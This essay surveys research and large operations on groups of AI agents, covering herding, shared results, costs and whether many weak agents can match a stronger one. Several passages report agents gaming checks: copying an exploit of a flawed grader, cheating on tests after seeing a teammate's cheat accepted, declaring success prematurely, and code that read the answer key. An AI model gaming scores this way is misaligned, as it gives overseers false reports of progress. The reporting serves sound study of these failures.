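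Chai rates a group by either the share of steps it finishes or the best score it finds. Adding agents clearly helps with the first, but the best score depends on which direction a search takes and how far it goes. In the real searches, the best result came more than 90 per cent of the way along. In a simulated task, separate attempts explore different directions, and only about one direction in six contains an excellent result. Ten separate attempts have an 84 per cent chance of including such a direction, but an attempt in that direction still has to go far enough to find the result. Dividing a budget among more teams lets the group explore more directions, while larger teams may get further along each one.

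Estimates show that the benefit of adding agents grows more slowly than the number of agents. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is worth only as much as having one agent spend three to five times as many tokens (Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 475*). If the same rate continued, using a hundred times as many agents would be worth as much as having one agent spend 9 to 25 times as many tokens. A group of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, but could finish in half the time because the four worked in parallel.

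This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that a team's advantage over independent agents grows with its size, because Ord compares a group with one agent that keeps working, while Park and colleagues compare it with agents that never share anything. Larger groups can even be less accurate. *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026) reports that accuracy in a simple game peaked early and then declined as the group grew.

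### Letting agents see less

The results for large teams don't show whether the problem is too many members or too much shared information, because adding members to a forum also adds shared information. In *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, Bakker (2026) kept the number of agents at 32 and changed only which agents could see each other's attempts and scores. The agents worked on a hard optimisation problem from the ALE-Bench benchmark. In one condition every agent saw the work of all the others, and in the sparse networks each agent saw the work of only three or six.

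When agents could see all of the group's work, more than half of them ended up working on versions of a single program. They reached that point about twice as fast as agents in a sparse network. The program was only slightly ahead of the others at the time, so small early differences may have determined which program they settled on. Progress then levelled off on a separate set of test cases that the agents could not see.

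A group that commits early to one approach may miss the best one. Suppose ten approaches look equally good at first, but only one leads much further. A group that commits to whichever happens to be ahead has a one in ten chance of picking the right one, while a group that keeps four going has a four in ten chance of including it. Committing early does less harm when early scores predict later ones, as they do to some extent in Chai's simulated tasks.

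The sparse networks kept a variety of programs for longer and continued to improve. After the fully visible groups had stalled, the sparse ones gained 5 to 16 times as much on the hidden test cases. These multiples are large partly because the fully visible groups were hardly improving by then.

Bakker ran each condition only three or four times, because every run had 32 agents writing about a million tokens each. A smaller set of runs with another model and another problem showed the same pattern. The direction of the effect is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. Two optimisation problems are also too few to determine how many links an agent should have.

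Copying was also common in the forum teams that Wang and colleagues studied. In one team of nine on the pollution task, six of the other eight members resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Many teams on this task tried to avoid duplication by announcing each experiment in advance, but this only partly worked. In two runs where the announcements could be matched with submissions, about a third of them were for settings a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

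Groups sometimes limit their own contacts. In SwarmWorld, the simulated world where agents build devices, the agents formed lasting neighbourhoods connected by a few members, according to Stephen Downes's (2026) commentary on the paper by Pal, Wang and Buehler. No one had assigned this arrangement. It resembles a sparse network, but the fact that it formed doesn't show that it made the agents more successful.

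### When the copied success is false

Herding does more damage when the leading score does not reflect real progress. Bakker's agents could check their progress with a local grader, but its scores did not always match performance on the hidden test cases. When all the agents could see each other's work and one exploited this weakness, nearly all the others soon copied it. Over 90 per cent of the resulting late gains disappeared on the hidden cases.

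This happened in all four fully visible runs for which Bakker reports it, but in only one of 13 sparse runs. The numbers are small, but a split this extreme would occur only about once in 480 times if visibility made no difference. But false scores don't account for all the herding, because agents with full visibility still converged early when Bakker prevented them from exploiting the grader.

Agents may be more likely to copy a false success if they see it rewarded. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) discusses a Harvard preprint in which 94 per cent of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer then placed an approved shortcut around a test in a software project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the shortcut. Mawer thinks the habit spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code itself.

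Bakker's results fit this explanation, since those agents saw high scores next to the attempts that had earned them. Mawer's 200 runs involved one agent product and a shortcut that a person had planted, so they are weak evidence about groups that compete on a visible score. No run removed the shortcut either, which shows that a false success can stay in a shared store even if no agent imitates it.

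Separate teams keep such errors from spreading to the whole group, but this helps only if a sound final test can tell which teams' results are good. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw in the grader and, if one does, all its teammates copy the false result. A single team of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of ending up with only worthless work. If the agents are split into ten teams of ten, each team's chance is about 10 per cent, so on average nine teams still have sound results.

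If the user then picks the team with the highest score from the same grader, a team that exploited the flaw will probably win, and the chance of a false result returns to about 63 per cent. A reliable test that the agents can't see would avoid this, and the user would need to run it on only ten finalists. Wang and colleagues left out runs that exploited a known scoring flaw on two of their tasks, so their comparison of team sizes doesn't include this risk.

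The shared store that lets a whole group build on one agent's rare success therefore spreads a false success just as quickly. Even a real success can draw agents away from approaches that might have produced the next one.

### Older evidence from people and robots

Lazer and Friedman found this trade-off in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), which simulated problem-solvers who copy more successful neighbours. On complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better in the short run but worse in the long run, because slower networks preserved a greater variety of solutions. Over intermediate periods, moderately connected networks did best. This suggests that the right amount of sharing depends on the deadline, and a group with only an hour might do well to let everyone see everything.

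*When less is more* (2021) describes a related effect in a swarm of robots that had to agree on the best option and then reconsider when the environment changed. Having many connections could spread information faster, but it made the swarm worse at changing its choice. When connections were sparse and local, a minority of robots that had noticed the change could get the others to switch. A group of AI agents needs the same ability when one member discovers that an accepted result is false.

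Some links between teams may work better than complete separation. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010) simulated an organisation divided into subgroups and found that it learned best with a moderate number of links between them. The parallel teams that Wang and colleagues tested had no links, so a stuck team could not learn from one that had solved the problem.

Agents could also share everything, but only some of the time. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) had groups of three people look for the shortest route through a set of points. People who saw each other's routes occasionally did as well on average as those who saw them constantly, and found the best route about as often as those who never saw them. Bakker varied who could see whom but not when, so we don't yet know whether periods of separation would help agents in the same way.

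## What large operations of many agents have shown

Companies and research groups have also set agents to work on projects much larger than these experiments. None repeated the whole project with agents that could not share results, or with one agent that had the entire budget, so the outcomes show what the agents achieved as a group, but not how much better they did than they would have done alone.

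| Operation | Agents | Duration | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (Cursor) | About 2,000 at the peak | About a week | Trillions of tokens |
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 |
| Navier–Stokes proof (OpenAI) | About 10,000 in the successful group | 88 hours, then 17 to formalise the proof | Several million dollars |
| Society of AI scientists (35 laboratories) | 936 | Twelve weeks | $52.65 for its journal's 1,408 reviews |

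### Organising two thousand agents

*Towards self-driving codebases*, by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, describes how the company, which makes a programming tool, had agents write a web browser from scratch. The first attempt used a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the overall task and often announced success far too early. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did better and could build a simple browser without JavaScript, the language behind interactive web pages. Lin turned to groups of agents because one agent would have taken far too long to build a complete browser.

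Three ways of organising the group failed:

1. **Equal agents with a shared file.** Each agent locked the file while it claimed a task, and agents often forgot to release the lock. Twenty agents got through about as much work as one to three would have. They also chose small, safe changes, so nobody took on the hard parts.
2. **A planner, an executor and workers.** One agent planned everything in advance, another oversaw the workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. The group had to wait for its slowest worker and could not correct a bad plan until the next round.
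3. **One executor in charge of everything.** This agent planned, delegated, reviewed and merged the work. It sometimes stopped launching workers, did the work itself or declared the project finished early.

In the design that worked, planners divide the project and hand parts of it to further planners. Workers don't communicate with each other. Each completes one task on its own copy of the code, then returns a note with its results and concerns. Lin also removed an agent that had checked and merged the workers' code, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

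This hierarchy succeeded, although managed teams did badly in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The tasks may explain the difference. In those experiments, all the agents were looking for the best answer to the same problem, so a discovery by one could help the rest. A browser has many separate parts, and the planners' main job was to keep workers from interfering with each other.

The code, the planners' notes and copies of the official web standards all outlasted the agents that used them. Lin explained in an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that the agents checked their work by using the compiler for the Rust programming language, which rejects many faulty programs, and by comparing screenshots with a reference image.

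Cursor deliberately let some errors through. When every change had to be free of errors, a single typing mistake could stop the whole group, and many agents then tried to fix it at once. With a looser rule, small errors appeared and disappeared at a steady rate. Most of these mistakes were less dangerous than the accepted error in the payroll arithmetic, which ruins everything built on it. The compiler would keep reporting them until an agent fixed them, whereas nothing draws attention to an error that a check has wrongly accepted.

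The agents produced over a million lines of code that could display pages from Wikipedia, GitHub and CNN, though slowly. They had switched JavaScript off because their engine for it was unfinished, and they had used outside libraries for parts they were supposed to write themselves.

Nobody could steer a run once it had started, but people rewrote the instructions between runs. The first simple browser's structure could not grow into that of a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions. Its saved steps worked but did not lead to the goal. In a later run, the agents badly broke the codebase by reorganising all of it, but they had it mostly working again within a few days.

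The closest thing to a comparison is a browser that a programmer, annoyed by the publicity, built with a single agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the programmer directed the agent for three days, and that the resulting 20,000 lines of code display formatted pages without outside code libraries. Cursor's agents wrote about 80 times as much code. This isn't a fair test of one agent against many, because the two browsers have different features and a person guided the single agent. It does show that line count is a poor measure of what the larger group achieved.

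### A compiler and its tests

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes an operation much closer to the payroll example. Carlini asked 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

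Whenever an agent finished a task, a program started a new session with an empty context window. The new session had only the shared code, progress notes and lists of failed approaches to work from. Nearly 2,000 sessions were run, and each cost about $10. To claim a task, an agent created a lock file named after it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Locks worked here but not at Cursor, perhaps because each task had its own lock file, so agents did not have to wait for a single shared one.

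Carlini put most of the effort into tests and into making their output easy for agents to use. The agents ran existing collections of compiler tests and tried to compile real programs. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change.

The kernel exposed a limit to working in parallel. While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could take a different one. But the kernel was one enormous test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that already handled the kernel correctly:

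- GCC compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files, and the new compiler handled the rest.
- If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files given to the new compiler.
- If it failed, the agent gave more of those files to GCC until it had found the cause.

Agents could then work on different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were combined, and finding those required another method. The agents were skilled enough to fix the bugs, but a person had to split one joint test into many smaller ones.

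The finished compiler has 100,000 lines. It can build Linux for three families of processors, several large databases and the game Doom, and it passes 99 per cent of the tests in most collections. However, it relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it produces with optimisation run less efficiently than those GCC produces without it. Carlini tried hard to remove several such limits, but new features and repairs frequently broke what already worked. In the payroll calculation, progress also slows as the chance of breaking a finished stage approaches the chance of completing a new one.

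In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, was generally impressed by the code. Lattner thinks such work automates implementation, which makes design and judgement more important. The project was also unusually easy to check because good C compilers such as GCC already exist for comparison, whereas a team writing a new kind of program would have no such reference.

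### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a singularity can form when a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

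OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and send messages within their group. Staff asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked on one of these for about 50 hours and found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction.

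Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents from other problems to it and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The successful group had received such guidance. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

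This arrangement kept groups separate for a time and then linked them, much like the moderately connected subgroups that learned best in Fang, Lee and Schilling's simulation. Communication was a small part of the work within the groups. Agents in the Navier–Stokes effort produced about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens.

The final check was very strong because GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. OpenAI mentions Lean only for the finished proof, so it isn't clear how the agents judged partial results.

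The proof also built on earlier human work. By 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had produced a singularity in a version of the Euler equations by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers of flow. Their method needed a non-smooth force, but the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. The missing step was still very hard, but the agents did not have to invent the whole strategy.

Another team got close with far fewer people and no reported use of large numbers of agents. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with several AI models, had a computer-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force by 22 August. Rumours about their work prompted OpenAI's effort. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method. According to Scientific American, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that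 OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

Bubeck put the cost of computation at several million dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, though the actual cost of running OpenAI's internal model is unknown.

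### Nine hundred AI scientists

The other three groups each had a definite goal. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues let agents research broad topics and publish their work for each other. Maier (2026) summarises the study in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Human operators supplied hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents produced 936 studies, most of them experiments on small language models.

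The agents posted their papers, code and data on a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Other agents could use these records to recompute a study's main findings, and in their audits they reproduced every claim they tested.

Agents checked papers much less reliably when they only read them. One laboratory founded a journal whose referees read only the text of each draft. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the weakness. A referee's objection therefore gave almost no information about whether the authors had fixed the flaw.

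Running code produced much better evidence. An agent editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into tests and ran them on the original data. Tests of 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion, as did tests of 24 of the 120 minor ones. When the journal's editor read the code of three waiting submissions, it found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. Code that was supposed to test one answer looked it up in the answer key instead. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own study and withdrew it. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

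Agents drew unsound conclusions even from correct numbers. Of 552 summaries that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent presented this as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and interpreted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer new concepts. The evidence is two comparisons, one stronger than the other.

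In the first, two language models rated 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints without seeing the authors' names. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. The novelty gap is small, and the raters read only text. That kind of judging had failed the society's own tests.

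The second comparison, in continual learning (the study of how models can learn new things without losing old ones), found a much larger gap. Of 166 human papers, 90 per cent introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20 per cent of 125 agent studies. Among the human papers, 76 per cent proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11 per cent of the agent studies. All the human papers had been accepted at major conferences, while the agent studies had not gone through any such selection. This explains some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

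### Accumulation or parallel labour

The compiler is the clearest case of accumulation. An average session produced about 70,000 output tokens. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, writing out the finished program would fill 14 such sessions, before any testing or correction. No ordinary session could have written it alone, even with luck, so the compiler must have depended on work saved from earlier sessions. This doesn't show that it needed 16 agents. One agent restarted 2,000 times, keeping its files between sessions, might have finished in about 32 weeks, or sooner, since it would not have had to merge its changes with those of other agents.

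Cursor's browser also grew from saved code, but agents could develop many of its parts at the same time. Using many agents mainly allowed more work to be done in parallel, and how much of that work was useful depended on how well the planners divided it.

In the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI passed results between groups by including the Euler proof and insights from other groups in later agents' instructions. There was no comparison group without this material, so we can't tell whether it made the Navier–Stokes proof possible, made it faster or made little difference.

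The AI scientists had the most elaborate shared store but showed the least sign of accumulating knowledge. If agents had built on each other's findings, their papers should have formed long chains of citations. Maier reports that the chains were no longer than random citation would produce. This measure is imperfect, because a citation can be superficial and agents can use an idea without citing it. Still, most of the society's output looks like the result of agents working in parallel, with good checking. In controlled trials within the study, agents that could see each other's scores also clustered around an early leader, as agents did in Bakker's experiments.

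Agents that share a literature can produce new results when answers can be clearly checked. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents that chose their own directions and built up a common scientific literature without a coordinator. They worked on two case studies and 12 problems that involved finding a mathematical object with certain properties. They obtained new results on five problems. For example, they found new ways to arrange 604 equal balls around a central one in eleven dimensions so that all of them touch it.

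An agent can usually test whether such an object beats the previous record, whereas rerunning an experiment can't show whether its question was worth asking. This could explain why Wesley's agents found more new results, but the two groups also used different models and worked on different tasks.

Checking can also become the slowest part of the work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), groups of ordinary coding agents were given a topic and told to keep making correct and useful progress. Within weeks they had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs in five areas of theory. The researchers found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but they estimated that a full review would take them months, so more agents would only have added to the work waiting for review.

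### What the models contributed

Part of the success in these operations clearly came from better models. Carlini had tried the compiler project with earlier Claude models. Those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test collections but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could. Cursor also found that the choice of model mattered. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that GPT-5.2 kept going on long tasks, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

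This fits the first premise, since a store is useless if no agent can take the next step. But a stronger model would also do better alone, so its success in a group doesn't show how much the group added.

The group's contribution is harder to separate from the model's in the Navier–Stokes work. OpenAI describes its internal model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and staff replaced it with a further-trained version during the work. OpenAI reports no attempt by one agent, or by thousands of separate agents, with the same model and budget. The result shows that a very large group of very strong agents can solve a famous problem, but it provides little evidence about what weak agents could do.

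Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026. They judged that agents sharing a message board had reached milestones that even very long-lived single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached.

Published operations also overrepresent success, because organisations have more reason to describe projects that worked. OpenAI started its agents on every open Millennium problem and several others, then concentrated on the one that looked most promising. The proof took 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens, but an estimate of the tokens needed for such a success should include the other 170 billion. Carlini and Lin each reported their failures in detail, but they kept changing their tests, instructions and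 agent roles until the system worked. The final runs show what people and agents achieved together after those changes, so a team that copied only the number of agents could expect much less.

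## Whether many weak agents can equal one stronger agent

For about $1,450, a company can run a strong model five times on a hard problem or a small model 80 times. The group of small models may do what none of its members could and still be the worse purchase, because the strong model is not one of those members. Which is better depends on the task and on whether the comparison holds agents, tokens, hours or dollars equal.

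### An equal-price comparison

Wang and colleagues compared single agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, with teams of ten agents running on the small Qwen model from their study of team size. Qwen ran on the researchers' own graphics chips, and they assigned each Qwen agent a flat share of the chips' hourly cost, about $18 for twelve hours. They calculated Sol's cost from its token use. The table shows the three tasks for which they report both scores and the number of teams.

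| Task | Best of five Sol runs | Best of the Qwen teams at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 47.9 | 52.0 (eight teams) |
| Mapping rock from gravity measurements | 19.7 | 29.0 (four teams) |
| Classifying nodes in a network | 84.6 | 86.9 (three teams) |

The score on the proof task, the Carleson formalisation, is the percentage of gaps that an agent fills. The Qwen teams also won at choosing which data to label, so they won four of the eight tasks with at least five Sol runs. Sol won the other four, one of them by only 0.78 to 0.77.

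On the proof and node tasks, one Sol run beat an average Qwen team, but the best of several teams overtook Sol. Sol's results vary little, so further runs add little. On the node task, a single Sol run scored 83.0 and the best of five scored 84.6. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so Sol's standard deviation is about 1.4 points. A Qwen team averages only 79.0, but its standard deviation is 8.5, so under the same assumption the best of three teams would score about 86. Sol kept its lead where its average was much higher or where its own results varied widely. On the attention program for a graphics chip, one Sol run reached 20.2, while the best of ten Qwen teams reached 16.5.

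The result changes with what is held equal:

- **Agents.** Sol wins easily, since one Sol agent can beat ten Qwen agents.
- **Time.** The teams need no more hours than Sol if they all run at once, but 80 Qwen agents then occupy about 27 graphics chips.
- **Tokens.** At list prices, a Sol output token costs eight times as much as a Qwen one, and an input token 16 times as much. With equal numbers of tokens instead of equal spending, the Qwen agents would have far fewer attempts.
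- **Money.** When Wang and colleagues priced Qwen by its tokens instead of its chips, the best Qwen arrangement matched or beat Sol on six of the eight tasks instead of four.

A price cut by either supplier could therefore reverse the result without any change in what the models can do. The estimate of Sol's cost is also an upper bound, which favours the teams in this comparison. All these tasks have a scorer that can pick out the best result. If the checker instead passes too many wrong answers, a weak model may never match a strong one, however much is spent on it.

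### Strong models in teams

Wang and colleagues did not run teams of Sol agents, but their formula gives the score such a team would need. A team of five costs about as much as five separate runs. On the node task, choosing the best of five separate runs adds 1.6 points to the average, so a team would be worthwhile if sharing raised its average by more than that. To beat the three Qwen teams, it would have to average 3.9 points more than a single Sol agent. When a model's results vary little, choosing among repeated runs gains little, so little is lost by running a team instead.

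In a digit-recognition task run by Park and colleagues, four Sol agents that shared results produced a much smaller program than the best of four working alone. In their longer runs on the packing task, the best team on the weaker Sonnet 4.6 (0.910) beat the best single agent on the stronger Opus 4.6 (0.893). The best Opus team (0.922) beat both. There were only two teams of each kind, so these small differences could be due to luck. The record of 0.945 came from one of 20 Sonnet teams in a shorter test, so the number of teams may have mattered more than the choice of model.

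A strong model does not always gain as much from a team as a weak one does. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, gained less on tasks it already did well. But a weak group can still lose its advantage over a strong agent, because the strong model's owner can form a group too.

According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro already run several instances of a model on the same task, and Claude Research gives different agents different parts of a task. A customer who compares a group of agents with one of these products, thinking the product is a single strong agent, may therefore be comparing two groups.

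### Speed or intelligence

Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents greatly increases speed but adds little intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He disputes the prediction that huge numbers of agents doing AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. He says that gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether.

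Naam's main evidence is two charts comparing the gains measured in experiments with those assumed in studies that predict an explosion. The measured gains are much smaller at 100 agents, and the gap grows to several orders of magnitude when he extends the curves to a billion agents. He also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. That figure is weaker evidence about groups, because a shortage of computing power can limit the number of experiments however many agents there are.

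The billion-agent chart depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Naam counts the gain from going from one agent to ten as one unit. The table shows what three simple assumptions then imply.

| Assumption | Gain with 100 agents | Gain with a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best of independent attempts, with normally distributed scores | 1.6 units | 4 units |
| Every tenfold increase adds the same amount | 2 units | 9 units |
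| Every added agent adds the same amount | 11 units | 111 million units |

Experiments with 100 agents can rule out the last assumption, and this is the strongest part of Naam's case. They can't easily distinguish the first two, and no experiment has used anywhere near a billion agents. Naam acknowledges that there is less data than he would like and that better ways of dividing problems could change the conclusion.

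His choice of unit also hides how large the first gain is. The scores that Wang and colleagues report show the gains from both the first tenfold increase in agents and the next. For ten and 100 agents, the table uses the better of the scores for separate agents and for teams of ten.

| Task | One agent | Ten agents | 100 agents | Second gain as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 3.5 | 23.2 | 54.8 | 160% |
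| Attacking a web browser | 3.75 | 5.40 | 7.00 | 97% |
| Locating groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 79.9 | 109.0 | 94% |
| Classifying nodes in a network | 52.1 | 79.0 | 95.1 | 60% |
| Designing a stiff beam | 7.81 | 11.60 | 11.70 | 3% |

On 11 of the study's 12 tasks, the second tenfold increase added less than the first, as Naam would expect. But the returns vary too much between tasks for a single curve to represent them, and the gains go beyond speed. In Park and colleagues' experiments, teams of five solved the game LP85 in 65 per cent of runs, while 64 agents working alone never did.

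These results do not refute Naam's claim about very large numbers. LP85 shows that five agents can reach something that one rarely or never reaches, but newer models solve such games easily, so we can infer little from it about problems that no current model can solve. It also doesn't show that a thousand agents would reach further than five. We can also infer little from Naam's curves about whether a small group that keeps its results could go on improving for months. He leaves open whether groups can produce the conceptual breakthroughs that self-sustaining progress might need. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't settle this because it had no comparison group.

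Having many weak agents is not enough to match one stronger agent. Tech Jack Solutions' *2 Million AI Agents, No Collective Intelligence* describes the Superminds Test, in which a society of reportedly two million agents failed to outperform a single frontier model on complex reasoning tasks. Adding agents can speed up work, but only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, which cannot double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers work on it, because they have to find, implement and test improvements over several rounds.

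Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the argument matters while the underlying models are still improving so steadily. If they keep improving, AI progress as a whole need not slow, even if Naam is right that adding agents brings weak returns.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against "the World", an online team of about 50,000 people who chose each move by public vote. Michael Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World* presents the game as evidence that a large group can solve creative problems well beyond the ability of any member. The World lost after 62 moves, but Kasparov said he often couldn't tell who was winning, and he called the game the greatest in the history of chess.

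Nielsen gives much of the credit for the World team's play against Kasparov to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who collected the best ideas from the team's forum and from strong players. She put them in a public analysis tree, which showed the possible moves, the replies to them and the arguments for each. Players could see which lines others had already refuted, so they did not waste time on them. The World followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Voting does not explain how well the team played. Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, had easily beaten an earlier World team that also voted, and on one move against Kasparov, 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves.

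A chess player who commented on the essay objected that the crowd hardly mattered, because Krush and the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman did the work and the other voters only had to follow good advice. Both were strong players, though he put Krush 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov and Khalifman about 150 below. On the Elo scale, Krush would expect to take about 9 to 15 per cent of the points against Kasparov under normal conditions, and Khalifman about 30 per cent.

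The slow format also helped the crowd. With a day for each move, players could consult books and move pieces around on a board, which made Kasparov's speed of calculation less valuable. The commenter said he struggled in slow email games against opponents rated a thousand points below him, whom he could beat blindfolded at normal speed. The larger time budget would have helped a single strong player too.

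The game is therefore good evidence that a shared record can help strong people work together, but not that many weak players can equal a champion. Nielsen replied that many people had made significant contributions through Krush. To settle the matter, Krush and a few grandmasters would have had to play with the same amount of time but without the forum.

Relying on one coordinator also had a drawback. Later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn at move 54. Another adviser recommended a move that would have kept the draw, but the voters chose Krush's recommendation, which lost.

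### Novices and a proof

A majority vote doesn't help when the voters judge no better than chance. Suppose a thousand people with no training in mathematics have to judge a long proof that none of them can follow. If each of them is as likely to be wrong as right, so is the majority. If a persuasive mistake lowers each person's chance of being right to 45 per cent and they judge independently, the majority will be right less than once in a thousand times. Adding more novices would lower that chance further.

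The novices could succeed if someone rewrote the proof in a formal language with a small set of rules. Each novice could then check a few hundred lines against the rules without understanding the proof, and together they could establish that it is valid. Most of this ability would come from the formal language, and a computer could do the same job faster.

Finding a proof is harder because the novices can use the rules to check whether a line is valid, but not whether it helps complete the proof. If the proof needs an idea that no novice would propose, the group will fail at that step, however carefully it saves its other work.

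*Reinventing Discovery*, a Physics Today review of Nielsen's book of the same name, describes his more general view that online communities can become much better at solving problems together in fields with a "shared praxis", roughly meaning common methods for judging contributions. The novices lack this until they have the formal rules. A shared praxis is similar to the checker in the argument's second premise, which can tell successes from failures, but the argument still needs its first premise, that some attempts succeed.

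### Where the capability resides

Suppose the company in the payroll example replaces every agent after stage ten. If the new agents are copies of the same model, the work continues as before. Something similar happened throughout Anthropic's compiler project, where each session ended and a new one took over its files. So the capability does not belong to any particular agents.

The group's capability depends on its agents as well as the store. If the new agents can't read the programming language, the ten finished stages remain, but nobody ever completes the eleventh. The table shows the expected number of attempts to finish all twenty stages, for two kinds of agent and two starting points.

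| Chance of success at a stage | Empty folder | Nineteen stages finished |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 10 |
| 50% | 40 | 2 |

The nineteen saved stages spare the weaker agents 190 attempts but the stronger ones only 38. Switching to stronger agents saves 160 attempts if the folder is empty but only eight if it already holds those nineteen stages. Because the folder and the agents each affect how much the other helps, neither contributes a fixed share of the capability.

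Having a result is still different from being able to extend it. Once all twenty stages are in the folder, any agent that can copy a file can deliver the program, even if it couldn't have written it. The store preserves what earlier agents achieved, but the chance of going further depends on the current agents, the store and the checker together.

Ananthaswamy (2026) discusses older versions of the idea that many weak agents can equal a stronger one in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*. In 1986, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many simple processes that produce intelligence when they join "in certain very special ways". African termites a few millimetres long together build nests six or seven metres high. Ananthaswamy also describes a mathematical result that simple agents following simple rules can be equivalent to one larger agent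 that learns from many environments in parallel.

The equivalence makes it reasonable to attribute a capability to the whole group, but it doesn't show that the group can match any particular stronger agent. A useful claim about a group therefore specifies the model, the number of agents, the store's initial contents, the checker and the budget. Changing any of these may change what the group can do.

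### An experiment that would isolate persistence

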